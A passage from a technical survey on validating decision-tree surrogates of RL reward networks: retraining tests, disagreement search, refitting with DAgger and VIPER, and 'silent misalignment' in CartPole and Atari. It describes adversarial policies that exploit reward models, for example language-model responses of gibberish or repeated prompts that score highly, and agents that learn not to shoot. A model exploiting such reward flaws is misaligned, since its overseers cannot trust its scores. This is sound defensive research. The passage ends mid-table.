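*ReShap* fits its surrogates to 1,000 episodes of the original policy, so the data cover the states that policy visits. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, one decision tree chose the same action as its network in 78.0 percent of states and earned 45.6 percent of the network's return. Logistic regression matched the network in only 73.0 percent of states but earned 198.4 percent of its return. A linear regression had a return of −1,471 percent because its small errors added up over an episode until the spacecraft crashed. The paper concludes that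 return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one.

In another of its cases, one training algorithm produced a Ms. Pac-Man policy that took the same action at every step of its rollouts, so every surrogate matched it perfectly and the agreement was worthless as evidence. A reward network that is constant over the logged data would be just as easy to copy, and the copy would be uninformative about the network's behavior on other states.

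*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* compares ten distilled trees with their neural teachers, limiting the trees to a size of 1,024. In seven tasks the returns were close, and on a swimming task they were identical at 355. The tree was better in one version of LunarLander, with 233 against 149. On two running tasks it fell far behind:

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
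| HalfCheetah | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

The Walker2d tree's return also varied much more between episodes, so a test with few rollouts could have made the tree look anywhere from useless to nearly as good as the network.

Even the return may not reveal a difference. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, the tree that flipped between strong pushes kept its pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, a perfect score, but on real hardware the constant flipping would wear out the motor. The protocol therefore stores states and actions as well as scores.

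A distilled policy can also beat its teacher. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that simple controllers for an electricity grid outperformed the neural policy they imitated. The paper suggests this happened partly because the teacher had not finished training and still chose partly at random, while the students always took the action they rated highest. It also suggests that the students benefited from training only on records in which the grid was under strain, so they did not use capacity on quiet periods. Training the teacher longer might change the result, according to the paper.

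The equivalent for rewards would be a π_S that earns more ground-truth reward than π_R. That would be a good reason to train on S, but it would not show that S is faithful to R, since π_S could do better because S leaves out one of R's mistakes. The protocol therefore keeps the ground-truth score separate from R's score. *ORCAID* (2026), which distils controllers into sets of rules, similarly reports the error on test data separately from the ratio of the two controllers' returns.

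### Measures that avoid retraining

The protocol takes a lot of compute, since each comparison of S with R needs at least two training runs and preferably ten or more. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* used 540 runs for each reward function, covering three algorithms, six learning rates, three exploration rates and ten seeds, to make sure that its ranking of reward functions did not depend on a particular choice of settings. That many runs is practical only for small tasks.

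In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues object that retraining, besides taking a lot of computation, can produce a bad policy from a good reward if the algorithm is unstable, the settings are poor or the seed is unlucky. The result would then wrongly count against the reward. The corridor table partly answers this objection, since π_R beating π_S under S would show that the training on S had fallen short. But this check fails if both policies trained badly, because then nobody knows what a good policy for either model would have scored.

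Their alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), starts from pairs of trajectories, one from an expert and one worse. The method trains a policy to imitate the worse trajectories and estimates the value of each action from the expert's trajectories. It then uses these values to improve the policy in small steps until it reaches the expert's level. Wang and colleagues prove that each step raises the true return if the estimated values are exact, so the policies form a list in known order of quality. The candidate reward then scores rollouts of every policy on the list. PPAC is the rank correlation between the known order and the order given by these scores. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

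They tested the measure on five rewards of known quality. In a grid where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the true reward and a shaped copy of it both scored 0.98. Adding a small bonus for visiting an irrelevant cell lowered the score to 0.64, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.48. A constant reward scored −0.94. The pattern was nearly the same in HalfCheetah. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares the order of trajectories, was 1.00 for the first four rewards in both tasks, so it did not distinguish rewards with a harmful bonus from the true reward.

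The same idea would work for a surrogate, with R's ranking of the policies replacing the known order. It needs rollouts but no new training. The weakness is that no policy on the list has been optimized against the reward under test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score certifies a reward only within the coverage of the starting trajectories.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* defends ranking methods because they test how a reward orders all trajectories, while retraining tests only the ones it ranks highest. This is a good argument for using them to measure how well S describes R in general, but if S will train an agent, the trajectories it ranks highest are the ones that matter.

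In the corridor, the rank correlation depends heavily on which policies are compared. With only π_R and a policy that moves at random, both models rank π_R first, so the correlation is 1. When π_S is added, the surrogate ranks π_S first, π_R second and the random policy last, while the network ranks π_R first, the random policy second and π_S last, so the correlation drops to −0.5. One training run on S is enough to expose the error here, so a team that can't run the whole protocol could still add the checkpoints of a single π_S to the list of policies.

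## Searching for disagreement and refitting the surrogate

Rollouts of π_S and π_R show how much the surrogate S and the reward network R differ on the states those policies reach. Researchers can also search directly for states where the models differ. The methods below start with the weakest, which also takes the least compute.

### Ranking states that someone has already collected

The simplest search computes |S(s) − R(s)| for every logged state and sorts the states by this error, largest first. In the corridor, S returns 0.99 for all of cells 6 to 10. The ten logged states from cells 8 to 10 come first, each with an error of 1.99, and the eleventh state has an error of 0.01. These ten states are hard to detect from the mean absolute error, which was only 0.004 over all 10,000 logged states.

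The list can contain only states from the sample. A random fifth of that log has an 11 percent chance of including none of the ten. If the log had no states from cells 8 to 10, the tree would return exactly 1 from cell 6 on, and every error on the list would be zero. Adding rollouts of random policies and old checkpoints widens the sample.

Sorting also does not account for how long an agent can stay in a state. An error of 5 in a state that the agent passes through once affects the return less than an error of 0.5 in a state where it can stay for the whole episode.

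### Searching over inputs

A program can also start from a state and keep changing it to increase the disagreement. Gradient ascent does this using the slope of the models' outputs with respect to each coordinate of the state. It is harder to use when S is a tree, because S is constant inside a leaf. The search follows R alone until it reaches the edge of the leaf's box, with no information about what S returns on the other side. Evolutionary search needs only the outputs. It makes random changes to a population of states, keeps the states with the largest disagreement and repeats. Both methods can stop at a local peak, so they need many starting points.

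This kind of search isn't limited to states the environment can reach. In CartPole, it may return a state with the cart 50 units from the middle of the track, and in a game with image inputs, an image the game could never produce. R's output on such states is an arbitrary extrapolation, so R and its surrogate can disagree by a large amount without affecting any policy.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, dealt with this problem while looking for behaviour that was worth labelling. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model on recorded trajectories, which gives the likelihood p(τ) of any trajectory τ. It then builds hypothetical trajectories by maximizing

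J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

The term J(τ) measures how useful a label for τ would be. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of it: the disagreement within an ensemble of reward networks, the predicted reward, the predicted reward with its sign reversed, and the distance from already labeled trajectories. Lowering λ allows less realistic trajectories. A user labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral, the networks are retrained on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats. The users in these experiments were programs with access to the true reward.

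In one task, an agent must reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It starts in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, close to the trap, during testing. The early reward networks were trained on good states that lay up and to the right of neutral ones, and they predicted still higher rewards further in that direction. The first reward-maximizing trajectories therefore ended in the upper right corner, beyond the goal. Once the user had labelled these states neutral, the error disappeared. The final model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines collected labels only by running policies in the training environment, so they found no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

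The best value of λ depended on the task. Navigation needed λ = 0, whereas in a car-racing game the method worked best when it considered only trajectories possible under the learned dynamics. When Reddy and colleagues tested the agents from the same starting points as in training, ordinary rollouts worked at least as well as the synthetic trajectories. This suggests that synthetic states are most useful when people want to rely on the surrogate S in situations where nobody has run a policy.

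Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the procedure with people. The agent had to collect three apples in an arena with a cliff edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for a dynamics model, which predicts the next image from past images and actions. One contractor then watched 500 clips of random behaviour generated by the model and drew a curve of the reward for each. The researchers trained a reward model on these curves and searched for 200 more clips, half with the highest predicted reward and half with the lowest. They searched by adjusting the actions using the gradient of the predicted reward, computed through the dynamics model. Labelling took ten hours in total. The final agent collected two apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement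 learning, depending on the size of the arena. The ordinary agent collected all three apples but fell more than 900 times even in the best case.

The same search works for a surrogate if J(τ) is the sum of S − R along the trajectory. No human labels are needed, because R can score any state. Searching over actions limits the search to reachable states, as far as the dynamics model is accurate. Where the model is inaccurate, the search may exploit its errors, so researchers should replay the actions in the real environment or simulator before counting a disagreement.

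### Searching leaf by leaf

A small tree has few possible outputs, so a complete search is possible. In a leaf with constant c, the difference S − R is largest where R is lowest and smallest where R is highest. Finding the worst disagreement in the leaf therefore takes two searches over the leaf's box, one for the minimum of R and one for the maximum, so a tree with 20 leaves needs 40 searches.

Gradient search can find a low value of R in a box but cannot show that no lower value exists. Verification tools can. Suppose R is a tiny network with two ReLU units,

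R(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

and the leaf covers x from 0 to 2 with a constant of 0.9. *Interval arithmetic* is the quickest method. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so R must lie between −1 and 2. This would allow S to be as much as 1.9 too high. The true range of R is 0 to 1, so S is never more than 0.9 too high. The interval bound is too wide because it treats the two units as independent, although the same x determines both.

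Exact methods split each ReLU unit into two cases, on and off. Once every unit's case is fixed, the network is linear, and standard optimization finds its exact minimum and maximum for that combination. In the example, R equals x below 1 and 1 above it, so its range is 0 to 1. Each unit that could be either on or off within the box doubles the number of combinations, so exact proofs for large networks can take impractically long.

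In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) calculated how far a state in Pong, described by seven numbers, could change before a policy chose a different action. This took under 3 seconds per state for a decision tree with 769 nodes. For a neural policy, the verifier Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Verifiers have improved since 2018, but the network R is the slow part of checking S against R, even when S is readable.

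The search is trivial in the corridor because there are only two leaves to check. The left leaf covers cells 0 to 5, where both models return 0. The right leaf covers cells 6 to 10, where R ranges from −1 to 1, so S − R lies between −0.01 and 1.99. By the identity that links the gap to return, at γ = 0.99 a policy's return under S exceeds its return under R by at most 1.99 / (1 − γ) = 199 and falls short of it by at most 0.01 / (1 − γ) = 1. The regret of π_S is therefore at most 200.

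This bound covers every state in the boxes, including states the agent cannot reach. A box that limits two coordinates leaves the others free, so it contains many combinations of position, speed and angle that the physics never produces. If a leaf is open on one side and R keeps diverging from the surrogate in that direction, there is no finite bound, so the researchers first have to set limits such as the ends of the track.

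### Training a policy on the difference

To find out which disagreements a policy can reach, researchers can train a policy on the disagreement itself, with S − R as the reward. Its return adds up step by step:

J_{S−R}(π) = Σ γ^t E[S(s_t) − R(s_t)] = J_S(π) − J_R(π)

Let M₊ be the highest return that any policy can earn with S − R as the reward, and let M₋ be the highest return with R − S. By the definition of a maximum, every policy π satisfies

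−M₋ ≤ J_S(π) − J_R(π) ≤ M₊

The regret of π_S under R is at most the difference between the two models' scores for π_S plus the reverse difference for π_R. The first is at most M₊ and the second at most M₋, so

regret of π_S ≤ M₊ + M₋

Two optimal policies are therefore enough to bound the signed gap of every policy, including untrained ones. Multiplying M₊ by 1 − γ gives the largest possible on-policy gap per step.

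In the corridor, S − R is 1.99 in cells 8 to 10, −0.01 in cells 6 and 7, and zero elsewhere. The best policy for this reward always goes forward and averages 1.987 per step in the long run. With R − S as the reward, the reward is 0.01 in cells 6 and 7 and −1.99 in cells 8 to 10, so the best policy stops at cell 7 and averages 0.010. These two policies are π_S and π_R, so the bound on the regret is the 1.997 per step found earlier.

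Training on the difference also avoids mistaking potential shaping for error. If S is R plus a shaping term, a sorted list of |S − R| shows errors almost everywhere, but all policies get the same return on S − R from a given start. Rescaling is still a problem, because if S is 10 times R, then S − R is 9 times R, and the adversary is π_R with a large score. The researchers should put the two models on a common scale first.

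The bound holds only for the best possible policy, which reinforcement learning may not find. A trained adversary's return is therefore a lower limit on M₊, while the leaf-by-leaf search gives an upper limit. In the corridor, the largest reachable gap is between 1.987 and 1.99 per step. In a bigger task, the two limits may be far apart.

If S and R agree everywhere the untrained agent goes, the agent gets no reward to learn from and training can fail completely. Starting some episodes from the worst states on the sorted list may help, if the simulator allows it. A signed reward also lets positive and negative errors cancel along a trajectory. An adversary trained on |S − R| avoids this cancellation, and its best possible return bounds the mean absolute error under every policy.

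### Adversaries for language-model rewards

No published study appears to have trained such an adversary against a surrogate distilled from a reward network. The closest work concerns pairs of neural reward models. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that one reward model, R₁, scores highly and another, R₂, scores poorly. Their method is called Adv-RM. The adversary's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

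R₁(x, y) − λ × R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above a threshold

The threshold is the average score that R₁ gives to the initial language model's responses to the same prompt. Responses that score below it receive a large penalty. The researchers tried values of λ between 8 and 12. After training, they kept only the responses whose disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the level for ordinary responses.

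Bukharin and colleagues ran a synthetic test with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained R₁ and R₂, with 8 billion parameters each, on its labels using different random seeds. They counted an attack as a success if R₁ scored the response above average while the gold model scored it almost two standard deviations below average. The adversary succeeded on 93 percent of the training prompts and all of the test prompts. They also trained an ordinary policy on R₁ for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and only 1 to 3 percent of its responses met the same criterion.

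They then attacked three leading public reward models. Four people compared 50 pairs of responses per method without being told which method produced them. The four judged the adversary's response worse in 100, 83 and 79 percent of the pairs for the three models, although the reward models had scored it higher. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to text without punctuation. When language models were the judges, the attack's success rate was lower in most cases, once as low as 24 percent, but the adversarial text may have fooled them too.

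The unequal weights and the threshold both matter a great deal for anyone who adapts the method. With equal weights (R₁ − R₂), the success rate fell from 93 to 16 percent. The two models may both score a response highly and disagree only about how highly, which doesn't make it a bad response. This is less of a problem for a surrogate, since the researchers want to know the size of the difference. Without the threshold, the success rate was zero. A large λ makes the reward depend mostly on a low score from R₂, so the adversary can do well by writing text that both models score poorly. Such text poses no danger because a policy trained on R₁ has no incentive to write it.

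Bukharin and colleagues also checked whether disagreement is related to quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses, so small disagreements were almost unrelated to quality, but it was −0.70 among the adversary's responses.

They then used the responses to repair the reward model. They paired each adversarial response with a good ordinary one, labelled the ordinary one as better, added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired models outperformed the initial language model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a normal reward model, though their best performance was only slightly higher in the synthetic test. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the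 adversarial responses were too similar. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for normal training.

The method needs R₂ because nobody knows the true quality of a new response. If both reward models overrate the same response, the adversary gets no reward for finding it. A search for disagreement between S and R also misses any mistake in R that S reproduces. But its labels are exact, because R itself defines what S should return.

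### The worst case is not a forecast

An adversary may find states that no ordinary policy would visit. Suppose R is −5 in cell 0 of the corridor and the log contains no states from that cell. The tree stays the same and returns 0 there. The best policy for S − R now walks back to cell 0 and stays, earning 5 per step. But π_S and π_R almost never go there, because neither would gain reward by doing so.

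| Per step, in the long run | Original corridor | R = −5 in cell 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest S − R in any cell | 1.99 | 5 |
| Best policy for S − R | 1.987 | 5 |
| Gap under π_S | 1.987 | 1.987 |
| Regret of π_S | 1.985 | 1.985 |

The first two rows are worst-case bounds that hold for any policy, so they stay valid if someone later changes the training algorithm, trains for longer or starts the agent somewhere else. The gap under π_S is a forecast of the error if people train on S as planned. It would be wrong to report 5 as this surrogate's expected error or 1.987 as its largest possible error.

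The experiments with language models partly support the objection. The ordinary policy that trained for three times as long as was useful still produced very few responses as bad as the adversary's, so the adversary had gone well beyond what normal training reaches. But repairing the weaknesses that the adversary found allowed ordinary policies to train for longer without damage, which should not have happened if those weaknesses were irrelevant to ordinary training.

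A compromise is to limit the adversary to behaviour that S scores well, as the threshold in Adv-RM does. In the altered corridor, counting only cells where S is above its logged average of 0.198 excludes cell 0, so the adversary goes to the far wall. Another option is to train on S + c × (S − R) and raise c gradually from zero. Training at c = 0 gives π_S. As c rises, the policy earns about 0.99 + 1.99c per step at the far wall and 5c at cell 0, so it stays at the wall until c reaches about a third. Ordinary training could easily run into a disagreement that appears at a small c.

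How much the worst case matters depends on how S will be used. If a team will train one policy on S, in one known environment and with a penalty for leaving the logged data, the forecast is more useful than the worst case. If people will read S as a general description of R, an error in cell 0 matters even though the current policies never reach that cell.

### Refitting with dataset aggregation

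The obvious repair after a search finds bad states is to label them with R, add them to the data and refit S. This procedure comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, restate the problem it solves. If the learner makes mistakes in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, its cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 200, this bound is 400, twice the cost of failing at every step. One early mistake can take the learner to states missing from its data, where it keeps making mistakes until the end.

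Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a solution. As the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, each round has three steps:

1. Run the current learner and record the states it visits.
2. Record the action that the expert would have taken in each of those states.
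3. Add these examples to all the earlier data and retrain the learner on everything.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering a car in a 3D racing game and on playing Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods.

Bastani and colleagues adapted DAgger to decision trees in an algorithm called VIPER. DAgger treats all wrong actions alike, but in CartPole most wrong pushes do no harm and one made when the pole is about to fall ends the episode. VIPER therefore gives each state a weight:

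weight(s) = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a)

V(s) is the return the neural policy expects from s, and Q(s, a) is the return if the agent takes action a first and follows the neural policy afterwards. The weight of a state is the return the agent would lose by taking the worst action there. The standard CART algorithm then fits a tree to a sample drawn in proportion to the weights. In Pong, with 80 rounds of 10 rollouts, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that smaller trees can match the performance of VIPER's.

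### What carries over to rewards

R replaces the expert and can score any state in one forward pass, so labels take as little compute as they did in the original distillation. Controlling the on-policy gap does not require VIPER's weights, because by the identity the error at each state counts in proportion to the time the policy spends there, and rollouts already contain states in that proportion.

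The loop takes more computation for a reward surrogate than for a tree that imitates a policy. The tree can play the game itself, so collecting its states takes a few rollouts. A reward surrogate requires training a policy before there are any states to collect, so every round includes a full run of reinforcement learning, and more than one if different seeds give different policies.

DAgger's guarantee also carries over in part. It applies to *no-regret* learning methods, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data is one way to get this property, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that any other no-regret method would do. Let S_i be the surrogate in round i, π_i the policy trained on it, and L_i(S) the mean squared difference between S and R over the rollouts of π_i. For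 a no-regret method,

average of L_i(S_i) over N rounds ≤ (lowest average of L_i(S) that any one surrogate S can reach) + r_N

where r_N shrinks to zero as N grows. The smallest of N numbers cannot exceed their average, so in at least one round S_i agrees with R on its *own* policy's states nearly as well as the best surrogate of the allowed size agrees with R on the states of all the policies together. The on-policy gap in that round is at most the square root of L_i(S_i).

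This does not cover π_R, and the regret bound also needs the gap under π_R. Since R is frozen, π_R stays the same throughout, and including its rollouts in every round covers this case.

The argument is weaker for decision trees. Bastani and colleagues note that the loss for fitting a tree is not convex, so no online learning method gives the guarantee that DAgger requires. Refitting with CART is still a reasonable approximation of the method, but DAgger's proof does not cover it.

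More rounds also can't reduce the first term on the right, which depends on how well a tree of the allowed size can match R. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) criticizes VIPER and a related method on these grounds, because the trees they extract perform poorly when a tree can only approximate the expert poorly.

### Why the tree grows

The corridor's surrogate needs more than one split to fit the data once states reached by π_S are included. Suppose we add 2,000 states from the rollouts of π_S to the log, 1,997 from cells 8 to 10 and 3 from cells 6 and 7. The data then contain 8,000 states with a reward of 0, 1,993 with a reward of 1 and 2,007 with a reward of −1. If the refitted tree has only one split, the best place for it is between cells 7 and 8. The right leaf correctly returns −1, but the left leaf returns 1,993 / 9,993 ≈ 0.2 for every cell from 0 to 7, where the reward is either 0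 or 1.

A policy trained on this tree avoids the far wall, but the tree gives it the same reward of 0.2 in every cell on the left, so cell 7 is no better than cell 0. If the policy stays in cells 0 to 5, S is 0.2 too high at every step, and the reward under R is 0. The refit has replaced a gap of 1.99 with one of 0.2, but the regret is still about 0.99 per step. With a second split, the tree returns 0, 1 and −1 and matches R exactly. The rule against leaves with less than 1 percent of the data no longer prevents this split, because cells 8 to 10 now make up 17 percent of the data.

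Most networks need many more leaves than this. Suppose R rises by 0.3 per unit over a stretch of 10 units, and the tree must stay within 0.05 of it. Each leaf can then be at most a third of a unit wide, so the stretch needs 30 leaves. If R rises at the same rate in two coordinates over a 10 by 10 area, each leaf can be at most a sixth of a unit wide along each coordinate, so the area needs 3,600. Each new region that π_S reaches adds leaves in the same way. On HalfCheetah, Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to extract a tree that scored 4,014, against 4,189 for the neural policy. The tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read it as an explanation.

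Li and colleagues warn that DAgger-style data include states the original policy never visits, and that these states can still change the tree's structure. If a reward tree is limited to 20 leaves, splits used for the unusual states π_S reaches are not available for the states π_R usually visits. The surrogate may then have a smaller worst-case error but describe less accurately what R rewards in normal operation. Keeping the first tree and publishing a list of the disagreements next to it may serve readers better than a complete tree with thousands of leaves.

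But sometimes a small change is enough. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a neural policy, and the tree played perfectly in 50 test games. An automated solver then searched all starting states and found one, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The neural policy did not fail from that state, so the fault was in the tree. The researchers added a single node at the top that chose a safer action in that region, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The solver needed an exact model of the game's physics, which they had for this version but not for the Atari one.

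### Keeping the old data, and stopping

Fitting the new surrogate only to the latest policy's states can make it wrong on other states. In the corridor, the fitting data would be 1,997 states with a reward of −1 and 3 with a reward of 1. Three states are too few for their own leaf, so the tree would return a constant of about −1. Every policy would then be equally good under S, and the next one could do anything. If the fitting rules allowed the small leaf, S would return 1 in all of cells 0 to 7, and a policy trained on it could settle in cell 2, where R is 0. A third tree, fitted only to that policy's states, would return 0 everywhere and again lose the penalty in cells 8 to 10.

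Refitting the surrogate only on recent data undoes corrections from earlier rounds, so the loop can keep returning to the same errors. Wolf and colleagues' experiments with language models are consistent with this, since proxies trained on all rounds did much better than those trained only on the latest. Retraining can also suffer if the data are concentrated on high-reward behaviour, which is mostly what a well-trained π_S produces. This probably spoiled retraining for McKinney and colleagues. The training data should therefore keep the original log and some rollouts of weak policies.

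Published methods use various stopping rules. Reddy and colleagues continued until the user was satisfied with the reward model, and Bukharin and colleagues stopped when their attack failed. VIPER runs for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the best tree from any of them. This fits the guarantee above, which is that at least one round is good, though not necessarily the last.

For a reward surrogate, researchers can choose a tolerance in advance from the loss of return they would accept. If they would accept a loss of 5 points and γ = 0.99, π_S may lose 0.05 per step. The gaps under π_S and π_R can both add to this loss, so the tolerance for each gap is half of it, 0.025. The loop can stop when both gaps are within the tolerance. If the surrogate is also meant to hold for other policies, the gaps found by new adversaries trained on S − R and R − S should be within the tolerance too. The loop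 should also stop when the tree reaches the largest size that people can still read, and researchers should then report the remaining gap.

The states used for refitting can't serve as the final test because the new tree has been fitted to them. An old adversary can't either, because it learned to exploit the previous tree. Bukharin and colleagues found little or no transfer of adversarial responses from one reward model to another. The final check therefore needs policies and adversaries trained from scratch on the final tree, with new random seeds.

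## What a gap says about the surrogate and about the network

The refitting loop treats the reward network R as always right and changes the surrogate S wherever the two differ. This makes sense if S is meant to describe R. But an engineer may also want to know which of the two better describes what people want, and R can be wrong about that too.

*Faithfulness* measures how closely the surrogate S matches the reward network R, even where R is mistaken. If R rewards a car for braking whenever a dashboard light is on, a faithful surrogate does too. Any gap that remains after accounting for differences in scale and shaping is therefore a faithfulness error in S.

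By the standard of *alignment*, both models should match the ground-truth reward, and a gap shows only that they can't both be right. In any state,

|S − R| ≤ |S − truth| + |R − truth|

If the gap is 1.99, at least one of the models is off by 0.995 or more, but the gap alone doesn't show which one. Both models can also be wrong by any amount when the gap is zero, as long as they make the same error.

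### Four cases in the corridor

In cells 8 to 10 of the corridor, S returns 0.99 and R returns −1. The table also includes the reward that people intend for those cells. In the last row, R has failed to learn the penalty and returns 1 in those cells, so the tree fits R exactly.

| Case | R, cells 8–10 | S, cells 8–10 | Truth, cells 8–10 | Gap under π_S | True reward per step, π_S | True reward per step, π_R |
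|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S is wrong | −1 | 0.99 | −1 | 1.99 | −0.997 | 0.988 |
| R is wrong | −1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Both wrong, differently | −1 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.001 | 0.988 |
| Both wrong, the same way | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.997 | −0.997 |

Someone who has only S and R cannot tell the top three rows apart. If the far end of the corridor is a staircase, S is wrong and following π_S leads to a fall. If the far end is as good as cell 7, then R's penalty is an error learned from ten unusual states, and S is right there because the tree is too coarse to reproduce that error. In that case, refitting S to R would make S worse by the alignment standard.

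R's errors also do little harm in the second and third rows. They make R too low in cells that π_R doesn't need to visit, so π_R stays at cell 7 and earns almost as much as the best policy.

Kalra and Brown give a clear example of a tree that was at fault. Each cell of a 5 by 5 grid shows a handwritten digit from 0 to 3, and the digit is the reward. They trained small soft trees and a convolutional network on the same comparisons. In one version of the tree, each leaf was limited to the four possible rewards, and the leaves returned only 0 or 3. Policies trained on this tree earned 71.7 percent of the best possible return, compared with 99.5 percent for policies trained on the network. When the leaves could hold any value between 0 and 3, a tree of the same size reached 98.1 percent with soft output and 95.3 percent with hard output. The network's result shows that the comparisons contained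 enough information, so the fault lay in the form of the leaves. These trees were trained on preferences rather than distilled from the network, but a distilled tree with badly chosen leaves would fail in the same way.

Examples of the second case are harder to find because nobody has published the comparison. Good candidates are the false peaks that McKinney and colleagues found outside the doorway of their gridworld. A tree that put the whole outside half into one leaf would average the peaks away, and a policy trained on it might be better than the one trained on the network.

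### CartPole: two models with the same blind spot

Nothing in the comparison of S with R reveals the fourth case. Kalra and Brown produced something close to it in CartPole.

They collected trajectories by pushing the cart at random for 200 steps, continuing after the pole fell because ending the episode at a failure would have revealed part of the true reward. A program then compared clips by their true reward to produce 2,000 training comparisons. In these data, the pole usually falls long before the cart passes the position limit of 2.4 units, so the reward is already 0 and crossing the limit doesn't change it. The comparisons therefore contain almost no information about the limit.

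Kalra and Brown trained a soft tree with four leaves and a small neural network on the comparisons. They trained policies on each model in two settings. In one, the cart started within 0.05 units of the middle, as in the data. In the other, it started between 2.35 and 2.45 units away, at the limit. The table shows the mean true return out of 200, over ten seeds with 100 rollouts each.

| Policy trained on | Start near the middle | Start near the limit |
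|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| Ground truth | 200.0 | 172.0 |

Near the middle, the tree looks as good as the ground truth. Near the limit, the policies trained on the tree and on the network still balance the pole but let the cart drift out of range, and they score more than 150 points below the ground truth. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*, because a policy trained in the usual way shows no sign that the reward is wrong.

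The table reports true returns, so it doesn't give the size of the gap between the two models in each state. But the policies fail in the same way, and a team that had only compared the tree with the network would have found little to worry about.

Kalra and Brown trace the network's low figure of 156.3, the one visible difference in the left column, to three of the ten policies, which seem to have forgotten during training what they had learned earlier. The average over the middle half of the runs was 179.5, so the low figure is not good evidence that the network learned a worse reward than the tree.

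Before anyone trained a policy, the tree showed that the rule was missing. Its inputs are the cart's position and the pole's angle, so Kalra and Brown could map how each node divides the two-dimensional space. Nearly all the decisions depended on the angle, and no boundary appeared at a cart position of 2.4 units.

However, reading the tree could not have shown why the rule was missing. The true reward needs four yes-or-no tests and this tree had three, so it was too small even with perfect data. The network, with two layers of 16 units, was large enough but also failed, which suggests that the data were the main problem.

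The tree's map also shows only what the tree learned. Kalra and Brown had to train policies on the network to find out that it had the same fault. A faithful tree distilled from the network would have been a quicker way to check. Kalra and Brown list distilling existing reward networks into such trees as future work, particularly networks known to have led to unintended behaviour.

### Beam Rider and Breakout

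The Atari experiments use images, so the input space can't be drawn as a simple map. For each node of the tree, Kalra and Brown sorted game frames by the probability that the node sends them left, then looked at the frames at both ends. The comparisons came from an existing public dataset, and the neural baseline was T-REX, a convolutional reward network.

In Beam Rider, the player shoots enemy ships. One node of the tree gave a reward of 1 to frames in which a shot seemed about to hit a ship, and 0 to frames with the yellow flash that marks a destroyed ship. The flash should have earned a reward, but the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and Kalra and Brown conclude that the tree had associated the flash with losing a life. This explanation rests on a few frames. Adding the flash to other frames or erasing it, as Michaud and colleagues edited their gridworld images,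 would test the explanation directly.

Policies trained on the tree and policies trained on T-REX both moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. The average score over the middle half of the runs was still higher for T-REX, at 254.9, than for the best version of the tree, at 94.9. A surrogate and its network can therefore share an error even when there is a gap between them. Closing this gap by making the tree more like the network would still have produced an agent that doesn't shoot.

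In Breakout, the player earns points by hitting bricks with a ball. The tree rewarded frames with many missing bricks, and Kalra and Brown found no sign that it detected hits. In ordinary play, bricks go missing because the ball hits them, so the policies behaved sensibly. An agent that started with a half-empty wall would presumably collect reward without hitting anything.

### Asking people about the disputed states

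The most direct way to find out whether the surrogate or the reward network is wrong about a state is to ask people. A good question asks them to choose between two clips that differ mainly in the part that the surrogate and the network score differently.

In the corridor, an engineer could record three ten-step clips, one each of the agent staying in cell 3, cell 7 and cell 10. Two comparisons distinguish the first three rows of the table.

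| Comparison | Prediction of S | Prediction of R | Truth is −1 | Truth is 0 | Truth is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 7 or cell 10 | no preference | cell 7 | cell 7 | cell 7 | no preference |
| Cell 3 or cell 10 | cell 10 | cell 3 | cell 3 | no preference | cell 10 |

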